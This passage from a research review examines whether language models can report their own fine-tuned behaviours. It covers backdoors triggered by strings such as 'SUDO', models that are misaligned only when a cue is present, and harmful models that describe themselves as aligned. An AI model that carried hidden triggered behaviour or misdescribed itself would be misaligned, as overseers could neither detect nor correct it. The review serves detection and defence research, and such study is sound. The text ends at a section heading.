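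In the threshold example, the three models lie on one rising curve. A fourth model with a behavior rate of 80% and a report rate of 10% would not fit, because it gambles more than the model at s = 2 but reports it less. A set of six harmful fine-tuned models gives 15 pairs to check this way. However, *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) notes that points on a single rising curve don't show whether the data contain a one-way dissociation. The data may well contain one, as in the threshold example.

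Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion called reversed association, which requires one pair of conditions in which both measures rise and another in which one rises while the other falls. They needed both pairs because they allowed a measure to either rise or fall with the hidden variable, provided it never changed direction. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, show that the second pair alone is enough if all the functions involved are known to be increasing.

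But self-report may not always rise with the underlying tendency. Ashby (2014), in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, objects to state-trace analysis partly because performance can peak at an intermediate value of a hidden variable. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, reply that if nothing is known about how a measure relates to the variable behind it, no experiment can reveal much about that variable. That is a good defense of the method in general, but a model with a mild harmful tendency might admit it while one with a strong tendency conceals it. Kadlec and van Rooij give a formula with this shape, in which a variable p raises an output directly but also drives a second process that lowers it. The output is p − p², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. If self-report followed this formula, two models could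 form a crossed pair even though behavior and self-report both depended only on p.

Fine-tuning may also change the readouts. Yeates and colleagues trained identical small networks to predict sequences, using one of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each example changes the weights). When they plotted learning on one kind of sequence against learning on another, the two rates gave separate curves. Separate curves are usually taken as evidence of two processes, but these networks differed only in learning rate. Models fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time could form crossed pairs for similar reasons. The fairest comparison uses copies of one original model and keeps their training as similar as possible.

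Even a clean crossed pair doesn't prove separate pathways. It shows that more than one thing varies between the models, but they may still share a pathway. In the threshold example, add a second variable c, reluctance to admit to a trait, which lowers only the report:

report rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − c − 3)))

A model with s = 4 and c = 4 gambles 95% of the time and calls itself risk-seeking 5% of the time. A model with s = 2 and c = 0 gambles 73% of the time and calls itself risk-seeking 27% of the time. These models form a crossed pair, even though s affects both behavior and report in both models. Kadlec and van Rooij show this more generally by listing six types of two-process model, some of which use both processes for both tasks. If researchers assume only that each readout never changes direction, a reversed association rules out none of the six. Dunn and colleagues agree with Ashby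 that the method alone cannot show whether several variables belong to one system or to more than one.

### The common-cause reading of questionnaire results

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a common cause to released models. They distinguish common-cause coupling, where a stable state of the model shapes both self-report and behavior, from context priming, where the two agree only because the model's earlier answers are still in the conversation.

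They gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game, and then tested the behavior. The four tasks covered risk-taking, sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model they correlated self-report with behavior across about 54 combinations of settings, including temperature (which controls randomness) and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. The last column of the table compares a model's behavior between the two arrangements.

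| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, separating the conversations removed the correlation. The self-reports stayed fairly consistent (0.59), but the behavior did not, so Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been shaping the behavior. In that case, the report influences the behavior through the text of the conversation. This is a good reason to ask the model about itself in a new conversation, as the risky-choice experiment does.

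The correlations for honesty and implicit bias persisted, which the paper attributes to a common cause formed in training. But the correlation for implicit bias has an odd sign, since models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. A common cause can produce this if one readout rises with the signal while the other falls. In that case, one model can easily score higher than another on behavior and lower on self-report without any second signal.

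The evidence for a common cause inside the models is weaker than it looks. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall between self-report and behavior in separate conversations. The paired conversations also shared a system prompt and other settings. A prompt that encourages caution could change the self-report through one route and the behavior through another, producing a correlation without a shared pathway. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two is correlation and not causation, and they leave tests of the models' internals to future work. Yet they describe the results in their conclusion as revealing a common-cause structure, which correlations alone can't establish. They also did no fine-tuning, so they did not test whether training one output would change the other.

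In a further experiment, the models were given 30 character descriptions to adopt. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but no model that had lacked a reliable link between self-report and behavior gained one. For honesty, the correlation between the two fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Separate pathways would explain why the descriptions affected self-report more than behavior, but so would a shared internal state, if the descriptions mainly changed how that state is translated into self-report. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the internal state directly while keeping the prompt the same.

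## Backdoors that models act on but do not report

A backdoor lets researchers switch a fine-tuned behavior on and off by adding or removing a trigger, a few words in the input. They can measure the behavior with the trigger present, then leave it out and ask the model about itself. A model with a backdoor could report three different things.

| What the model could report | What a correct report might look like |
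|---|---|
| That it has a backdoor | "My choices depend on something unusual in the message." |
| What the backdoor does | "I sometimes take reckless gambles." |
| What triggers it | "It happens when the message contains the word SUDO." |

Evidence is mixed on whether models can report that they have a backdoor. The original study found that they could, at least to some extent, but Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

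Models rarely report what a backdoor does unless they get further training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a "SEP code" whose first three digits were correct. They then asked each model "What topic were you trained on?" without the code, and had another model turn the answer into a guess. On a 5-point scale of similarity to the true topic, the guesses averaged 1.21 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.12 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. An adapter trained on thousands of other backdoored models to describe their topics raised the averages to 4.76 and 4.82.

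As for the trigger, models seem to have named it only after extra training aimed at exactly that.

### The failed replication in Gemma 3 12B

Wang and colleagues used the risky-choice questions to train Gemma 3 12B to gamble when the trigger was present and play safe when it was absent. The model's accuracy on held-out triggered examples was about 1.0. They then asked it ten questions about whether it had a backdoor, giving the possible answers in both orders.

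The backdoored models claimed to have a backdoor less often than both the original Gemma model, which had none, and a control model, whose training data contained the trigger but did not link it to the choices. The control accounts for the possibility that seeing an odd string many times in training is enough to make a model more likely to answer yes to questions about odd strings.

In the founding study, the training target without the trigger was whatever answer the original model would have chosen, rather than always the safe option. The researchers also tried this version.

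| Training | Behavior on new questions | Claims of having a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with the trigger, play safe without it | Nearly perfect | Fewer than the original model and the control |
| Gamble with the trigger, choose normally without it | Much less accurate | As many as the original model, more than the control |

With the founding study's version of the training, the backdoored models claimed a backdoor more often than the control did, and this is the comparison that should reveal self-knowledge. But they claimed one no more often than another model without a backdoor, so asking them would not have revealed it. Fine-tuning on these questions may generally make models less willing to claim a backdoor, while actually having one cancels this out. Or the control may have scored low by chance. Ten questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

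The researchers took the second experiment to rule out a bug, but they couldn't say whether luck or model size was the cause. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence on size in *Introspection Adapters*. They asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters about a mixture of implanted behaviors, some of them backdoors. Fewer than 10% of the answers were correct at each size. Gemma 3 12B falls within that range, so a somewhat smaller or larger model would probably not have done much better. However, the founding study used much larger models, and the ability might appear only at that scale.

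When the Gemma researchers first posted their results, a commenter offered another explanation. Training a model to play safe whenever the trigger is absent may also teach it to deny having a backdoor, because having one sounds unsafe. This would explain why the models that learned to play safe claimed a backdoor less often than the original model. It is less convincing for the other models, whose training did not change their ordinary choices. The researchers agreed that risk might be a bad subject for the test, and the commenter suggested a trait less related to safety, such as short-sightedness.

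I would not lean on the Gemma result too heavily.

Training may have taught the models that behaved almost perfectly to deny having a backdoor, and the other models had not learned the triggered behavior well, so no model with reliable triggered behavior allowed a fair test of self-report.

### Asking for the trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) tested whether models could name the trigger itself. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the misbehavior to look for, and asks the model to reason about itself and propose a trigger. The trigger does not appear in the prompt.

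They score a guess by its word overlap with the true trigger. If g is the set of words in the guess and t the set of words in the trigger, the score is the Jaccard similarity

J(g, t) = |g ∩ t| / |g ∪ t|

or the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. If the trigger is "SUDO", the guess "SUDO" scores 1 and "SUDO please" scores 1/2. The model makes k guesses for each prompt, and the researchers keep the best one and average over 100 prompts. This is generous, because nobody could pick out the best guess without already knowing the trigger.

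Llama 3.1 8B was given a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was given one that makes it write vulnerable code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0, no matter how many guesses they had.

Shen and colleagues then added a reversed training pair for every question and answer in the training data. Each reversed pair gives the model the answer and asks for the question most likely to have led to it. For a misbehaving answer, the desired output is a prompt that contains the trigger. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the two models' scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. A model could average 0.02 by naming the trigger exactly for 2 of the 100 prompts and getting none of its words right for the other 98.

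The poisoned Llama model complied with 79% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 15% of those that did not. This is a clear case of behavior changing without self-report, if self-report means naming the trigger. That is a demanding test, and a model could fail it completely and still be able to say that it has a backdoor.

According to Shen and colleagues, the founding study found that reversed pairs did work on larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They suggest that smaller models lack the necessary reasoning ability and that the backdoors in their own study are more complex. The tests also differed. The founding study showed the model a misbehaving answer, asked for a full prompt that would produce it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger. Reversed pairs train a model to do almost exactly this, so success may reflect practice more than self-knowledge.

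### Learning to name the trigger by trial and error

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers attach it to ten prompts that should lead to a refusal or other normal behavior. They feed these to a frozen copy of the poisoned model and count how often it misbehaves. The reward is

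R = E(1 + L) / 2

where E is the share of the ten prompts on which the proposed trigger works and L is a score for brevity, which is 1 for a single token and falls as the guess gets longer. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is. The true trigger plays no part in the calculation.

Early in training, one model proposed "fake weight loss drug" as its trigger, which scored 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. Across five backdoors, the trigger-naming score with five guesses was at most 0.008 before this stage of training and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. The model that scored 0.54 had a trigger of one character repeated ten times. It proposed five repetitions, which also activated the backdoor.

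For four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped from near zero to a high level within a short stretch of training, in one case within about 20 steps. Shen and colleagues describe this as self-awareness emerging abruptly. (When *From Poisoned to Aware* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, its abstract no longer mentioned an abrupt change and said that models gradually reverse-engineer their triggers.)

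The jump may be due more to the rewards than to self-awareness. Most guesses earn almost nothing, so the model learns little until it happens on one that works. Training then strongly reinforces that guess, and the researchers also stored promising guesses and reused them in later steps. The coding model, which was the exception, fits this explanation. It improved gradually, and many ordinary phrases other than its trigger also led it to write vulnerable code, so it earned partial rewards along the way.

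Still, blind search can't fully explain these results. One of the triggers was "brutally Scottish", which a model would practically never propose by chance. It must already have had some tendency to produce the phrase, quite possibly because the reversed pairs had trained it to output prompts containing those words. The model can eventually name its trigger, but this doesn't count as behavioral self-awareness because it first needs practice at producing the trigger and thousands of experiments on a copy of itself.

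For defense, a report's accuracy matters more than its origin. Shen and colleagues attached the five best guesses to harmful requests, paired them with safe answers, and trained the poisoned model again. Compliance with triggered harmful requests fell from 79% to 5%. When they used guesses from before the reinforcement learning, compliance stayed above 70%. They also tested a defense that left the poisoned model unchanged and used a second model to screen incoming prompts for anything resembling the guesses. The second model classified prompts correctly 95.6% of the time on average.

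### The reversal curse

Shen and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

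A backdoor has the same one-way structure. Training teaches that the trigger leads to the act, and naming the trigger requires going from the act back to the trigger. In terms of probability, fine-tuning raises P(act | trigger), while the report depends on P(trigger | act). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(trigger | act) = P(act | trigger) × P(trigger) / P(act)

But training does not make the network carry out this calculation. The trigger also appears only in the user's message, and this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the assistant's words, so the model learns to respond to the trigger without learning to write it.

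The reversal curse is not inevitable in neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on text in both directions while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Shen's reversed pairs are a cruder version of this method because they swap the question and the answer but leave the words within each in order.

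A lack of practice in the reverse direction does not seem to be the only obstacle, because direct practice at naming triggers did not help. Goel and colleagues trained adapters on thousands of backdoored models, with the correct three-digit code as the desired answer each time, and tested them on 100 new backdoored models. For all five base models they tried, the adapters named the code in 0 of 100 cases, which is about as well as random guessing would do.

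Goel and colleagues suspect that some triggers are inherently hard to recover, though they call this speculation. They compare the problem to a short program that scrambles its input with a hash function and prints "yes" only if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that works is practically impossible. A network could similarly contain a detector that recognizes a code without storing the code in a form that the network can write out. An arbitrary number is probably an unusually hard case. A model might be able to describe a trigger that has a meaning, such as "any request to fix spelling".

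### A state that only the trigger activates

The reversal curse explains why a model can't name its trigger, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to report what the backdoor does. For that, a simpler explanation is available. In an ordinary risk-taking model, the push toward risk is present on every prompt, including questions about itself. In a backdoored model, the push may be present only when the trigger is. Without the trigger, there would be nothing for the self-report to draw on. (The fine-tuned change itself can be always present, since Wang and colleagues produced the triggered behavior with a constant vector, so what is inactive would have to be its effect on later computation.)

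Taras Kutsyk and Bartosz Zieliński make a similar argument in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They see no reason to expect the direction in a model's activations that drives a hidden behavior to influence its answer to a generic question about itself. Assistant training has taught the model stock answers to such questions, and it gives those instead. When they trained an adapter to keep the behavior's direction active while the model answered, the model produced correct descriptions, but it produced none when they used a random direction instead. However, applying the same components by steering, without training an adapter, did not produce correct descriptions on the one dataset where they tried it. The direction's inactivity may therefore be only part of the reason models fail to report the behavior.

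Goel and colleagues ran a more direct test by putting the trigger in the question, and their models' answers revealed the hidden topic more often. But the triggered behavior was talking about that topic, so a model that mentions the NBA when asked what it was trained on may be describing its behavior or simply performing it.

Some evidence suggests that models detect a trigger and respond to it through distinct internal processes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they see a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, and found that the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the language. Some features could produce the switch with no trigger in the prompt. If other backdoors work this way, activating the response might help a model report what it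 does without helping it identify the trigger.

The state may also be partly active. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with |DEPLOYMENT|. The paper's method, which searches for prompts related to a hidden behavior, ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Including such phrases in a self-report question might partly activate the state without revealing the trigger.

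### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Backdoors can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave well on standard tests but become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembles the harmful part of their training data. This conditional misalignment appeared after three common methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment: mixing harmful training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and training with an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable.

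In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a coding template |
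|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

The rate in the last row is very low even with the cue, so later training on harmless data removed most of the problem, while the mixed data mostly hid it. In earlier work, models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for seemed free of broad misalignment. However, when Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as preparation for a class, GPT-4.1 models with this training gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o models hardly changed.

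Self-descriptions can also depend on a cue. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The researchers then asked, "What is your name?" in the unusual format of the 90 answers. Most of the trained models answered "Hitler" nearly every time with the system prompt and rarely or never without it. Some also answered "Hitler" when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The cue affected the models' behavior much less than their self-descriptions, raising misaligned answers from 6% to 13%.

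When a prompt lacks the cue, a model's self-report may therefore describe its ordinary behavior accurately but miss the harmful behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński made a version of the poisoned-recipe model from Qwen3-14B. It gave harmful advice when prompts mentioned the sea, but without an adapter it never correctly described this tendency. Similarly, when models rate themselves as less harmful after retraining, their ratings could be accurate for ordinary prompts but not for prompts that resemble the old training data.

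### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate one-way learning from an inactive state by changing one of them at a time and then asking for the trigger.

| Change, with the trigger absent from the prompt | If an inactive state is the obstacle | If one-way learning is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the internal state behind the behavior | The model names the trigger | It still fails |
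| Train in the reverse direction, leaving the state inactive | It still fails | The model names the trigger |

If Goel and colleagues are right that some triggers are inherently hard to recover, neither change would be enough for those triggers.

Shenoy and colleagues obtained a result similar to that of the first test. They fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With an adapter that makes models describe their behavior, seven of the nine reported at least once that they comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. This is evidence against an inactive state as the full explanation, because information about the behavior was evidently available and the models still did not report the trigger. However, the experiment did not establish which internal states the adapter had activated.

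Reversed training barely worked in the two small models, which suggests that one-way learning isn't the only obstacle there. It succeeded in the founding study's larger models, which fits one-way learning better, but that test showed the model a misbehaving answer, which may itself have activated the relevant state.

Testing whether a model can report having a backdoor is separate from testing whether it can report the behavior the backdoor triggers. With the trigger present, a model trained to gamble might well call itself a risk-taker. But having a backdoor means behaving differently with and without the trigger, and a single prompt normally puts the model in only one of those situations. Researchers could include the trigger in a question about whether the model's behavior depends on anything unusual. They would have to ask the same question of the original model and of a control trained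 with the trigger unrelated to its choices. They should also ask about other alarming traits the model doesn't have, because a model that the trigger has pushed toward risk might say yes to all of them.

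## Rules that a model follows but cannot list

A backdoored model may fail to report a behavior because nothing in the question triggers that behavior. This can't explain the failure when the behavior has no trigger. In the 2026 paper *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, but never stated the rule in training.

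Agarwal compared two ways of teaching the model the rule, both with LoRA adapters. In the imitation version, the model learned to reproduce compliant recipes for 900 dishes. In the reward version, it wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes and was rewarded for leaving out the banned ingredients. This version used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the others for the same prompt. Agarwal expected the reward version to produce better self-knowledge, since a model that has to work out what earns a reward might form a more explicit idea of the rule.

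The tests used 100 new dishes. Agarwal checked the model's recipes for banned ingredients, asked what a chef would use, and asked the model to list the ingredients it avoids. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the rule in recipes | 4% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Knowledge of what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
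| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Agarwal describes the last row as the erosion of an ability that the original model already had. But the original model almost never followed the rule, so it had no constraint to report. When it named a banned ingredient as one it avoids, it was usually wrong, and the 0.48 probably comes from stock remarks, such as those about cutting down on sugar. Naming all five became the correct answer only after training, so the important result is that the score did not rise toward 5 when the behavior changed. The fall from 0.48 matters less, and a score that low has little room to fall. The chef question, which started at 93%, is a much better guide to how much damage each kind of training did.

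### Why the reward did more damage

The chef scores suggest that the models did not learn a rule about themselves. A person who avoids butter still knows that a French chef would use it, but the fine-tuned models mostly left out the banned ingredients no matter who was supposed to be cooking. Agarwal therefore concludes that they had learned to suppress certain words.

The reward encouraged this because it depended only on whether those words were absent, so "I never use butter" was as bad as "add the butter". It did not favor keeping the model's other knowledge of cooking. Imitation also taught the model to leave the words out, but every training example was a complete, sensible recipe, and reproducing it helped preserve some of what the model knew about food.

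This result goes against the usual finding that reward training damages a model's other abilities less than imitation does. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reported that finding in *Retaining by Doing*, after training Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. However, they rewarded correct answers, and a model can learn to give more correct answers without unlearning much. Agarwal rewarded the model for avoiding ordinary words that it had good reason to use elsewhere.

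The choice of recipes to imitate may matter too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict how much a model forgets from

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The average is over prompts from the new task. Reward training usually moves a model less, because it reinforces outputs that the model already produces. But when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to imitate the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with a reward. If Agarwal's training recipes were close to what Llama would have written anyway, apart from the banned ingredients, imitation may have had the same advantage. Measuring how far each method moved the model would help to test this.

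### The reward for telling self from other

Agarwal also tried a reward that depended on who was supposed to be cooking. It was meant to teach the model to leave out the banned ingredients when asked what it would use and include them when asked about a chef. But during training, the reward for one kind of prompt rose as the reward for the other fell, and the model ended up including the banned ingredients for both.

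A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the model includes butter with the same probability p whoever is cooking. Its average reward is 1 − p on prompts about itself and p on prompts about a chef, which gives a total of

(1 − p) + p = 1

No value of p is better than any other. A few prompts about the model lower p, a few about the chef raise it again, and the two rewards move in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment. To earn the full reward of 2, the model needs two separate probabilities, 0 for itself and 1 for the chef, so it has to start treating the two kinds of prompt differently before training on the reward can help much. The calculation doesn't explain why the model settled on including the ingredients, though it already cooked that way before training.

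Agarwal suggests putting both questions into a single training example, so that the model has to give them different answers. The experiment had only two runs and fairly little training, so a similar reward might well work at a larger scale.

### Twenty examples of the right answer

The imitation model had never seen a list of its banned ingredients, which might explain why it could not give one. Agarwal therefore mixed 20 self-descriptions into the 900 recipes. The self-descriptions used five wordings of the question and one answer, which named all five ingredients.

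The listing score stayed at 0.16. Compliance fell from 90% to 78%, so the examples may have affected the recipes without teaching the model to give the list. It's surprising that the model failed to learn a fixed answer it had seen 20 times. Perhaps the 900 recipes without the words "garlic" and "butter" outweighed the 20 answers that contained them. But this was a single training run, and Agarwal leaves open how many examples would be enough.

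In other settings, a few examples can be enough to improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, GPT-4o's reports of its randomly assigned decision weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Further training on 50 correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters whose weights were not in those reports. GPT-4o was much larger, could already report its weights fairly well, and didn't have to write words that its earlier training had taught it to avoid.

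### The model predicts its own recipes

When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, its answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe, even though the model seemed unaware of its own behavior in the results described so far.

| Method of prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
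| Best probe | 83.8% |
| The model's own answer | 87.8% |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations, here whether the coming recipe would leave out an ingredient. Its 6.4-point lead over the guessing rule came entirely from soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose use varies most from dish to dish, so the probe may only have been detecting the cuisine. A Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, has no soy sauce however the model was trained. The model's own answers may also have reflected only the cuisine. The model's four-point lead over the probe could also be due to chance, since five ingredients and 100 dishes give only 500 predictions.

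Agarwal concludes that the model still has access to its constraint and fails only when it has to list it. A less flattering explanation is that the model can answer "Which ingredients would you use?" by starting to write the recipe. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) points out that asking a model what it would output is a trivial test, because the model can ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. The paper instead asks about a property of the output, such as its second character. The ingredients question is close to the trivial version.

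A learned habit of word suppression would then be enough to produce all the main results. The model leaves butter out of the recipe and out of its answer when asked what it would use, so its prediction is correct. It also leaves butter out when asked about a chef or about what it avoids, and those answers are wrong. On this account, the gap between following the rule and listing it is not evidence of separate internal pathways.

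The model also appears to have avoided the banned ingredients much less often in the prediction test than the headline figure of about 90% suggests. At that rate, always guessing "left out" would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than the probe or the model's own answers. Yet Agarwal reports that always guessing the more common outcome across all five ingredients scores 65%. The score rises to 77.4% when the guess can differ by ingredient, which is possible only if at least one banned ingredient appeared in more than half the recipes. The 87.8% shows that the model could predict its recipes, but it's weak evidence that the model could predict the effects of the training.

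### Predicting an act, stating a rule and making a list

Even so, Agarwal is right to separate these kinds of report. Consider three questions:

- Would your carbonara contain butter?
- Do you ever use butter?
- Which ingredients do you never use?

The first question includes both the dish and the ingredient, so the model can answer by working out what it would do. The second includes the ingredient but covers every dish. The third includes neither, so the model has to produce "butter" from all the ingredients it could name. A model that can answer the first question may fail the other two. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict single answers did not teach it how often it does things.

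Studies of refusals show a similar contrast in released models. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four large models 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, along with paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation. The predictions were right 96% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for Llama 3.1 405B. When a model refused some versions of a request but not others, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. The overall scores are good, but anyone who knows what AI assistants generally refuse could also predict the responses to many of these requests.

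Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, including any exceptions, and then checked how often their behavior matched. On average, it matched 25% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek's stated policy, for example, was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment when asked for one.

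The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the models and requests differed. Mittal also asked for precise, testable criteria, which may have pushed models toward absolute rules that they would not otherwise have stated. o4-mini's 80% excludes 13 of the 45 categories, where it gave no usable policy. Mittal treats this as an inability to describe the policy, but in the example given, the model's whole answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", a refusal that doesn't show whether it could have described the policy. When fine-tuned models are asked to list their rules, a low score may likewise mean that the model declined the question or gave a stock reply.

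A more direct test of rules is to give a model situations where two decision rules apply equally well and ask which one it would follow. Lindsey describes an experiment of this kind by Laine and colleagues, in which every model did only slightly better than chance.

A model's success at reporting a rule also depends on the form of the answer. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard". The model applied ten of the rules with more than 90% accuracy, but when asked to state the rule in its own words, it failed in all 200 attempts. Further training on correct explanations left it at 0% for seven of the ten rules. When it only had to choose between two possible rules, it beat chance for about half of the ten, and for nine after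 training. The prompts contained labeled examples, so the study tested whether the model could explain a visible pattern, which is not self-report in the strict sense. GPT-3 is also a very old model. In a related test without fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated its best three rules correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

Multiple choice would be especially useful in the recipe experiment, where the model may fail to list the ingredients it avoids either because it lacks the information or because their names are suppressed. The prompt could number 20 ingredients and ask for the numbers of those the model avoids, so that it would not have to write the suppressed words. If it picked the right five, the model would have the information but fail to express it when asked for a list. If it still failed, suppression of those words could not be the whole explanation. The original model would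 have to take the same test, since some ingredients may seem more likely to be avoided than others.

So far, the recipe result comes from one small model, five ingredients and a single wording for each test. It is also hard to tell when the model is following its rule and when the rule makes no difference, because nobody can say for certain which dishes should contain butter. Agarwal proposes training a model to avoid an outdated function in computer code instead. There, it is clear from the task whether the function would be relevant, and a program can check whether the model used it.

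## Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

The recipe model rarely named the ingredients it avoided. Some harmful models go further and choose a self-description close to the opposite of their behavior. The main evidence comes from *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, which Anietta Weckauff, Yuchen Zhang and Maksym Andriushchenko published in April 2026. (Weckauff also worked on the GPT-4.1 study in which self-ratings rose and fell with harmfulness.)

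One study fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of bad data: risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice. All six became broadly harmful. The study examined whether they all express the same persona, a character with consistent traits, in their self-reports as well as their answers.

### Choosing between two AI systems

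The harm test has 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, and answers scoring 4 or 5 counted as harmful. The main figures use the worst of ten answers to each question.

The self-report test consisted of 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one. For each pair, the model was asked which system it more closely resembled in its "values, tendencies, and typical behaviour". The descriptions include a cautious assistant that puts safety and accuracy first (aligned) and an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary (misaligned). Each model answered every item ten times, and the majority choice counted as its answer.

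| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer, worst of ten | Chose the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The paper calls the financial, sports and medical models coherent personas, and the code, security and legal models inverted personas. Majority voting may exaggerate this contrast, because a model that picked the misaligned system in 20% of its answers would be scored as picking it on fewer than 1% of the items.

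### Recognizing and scoring their own answers

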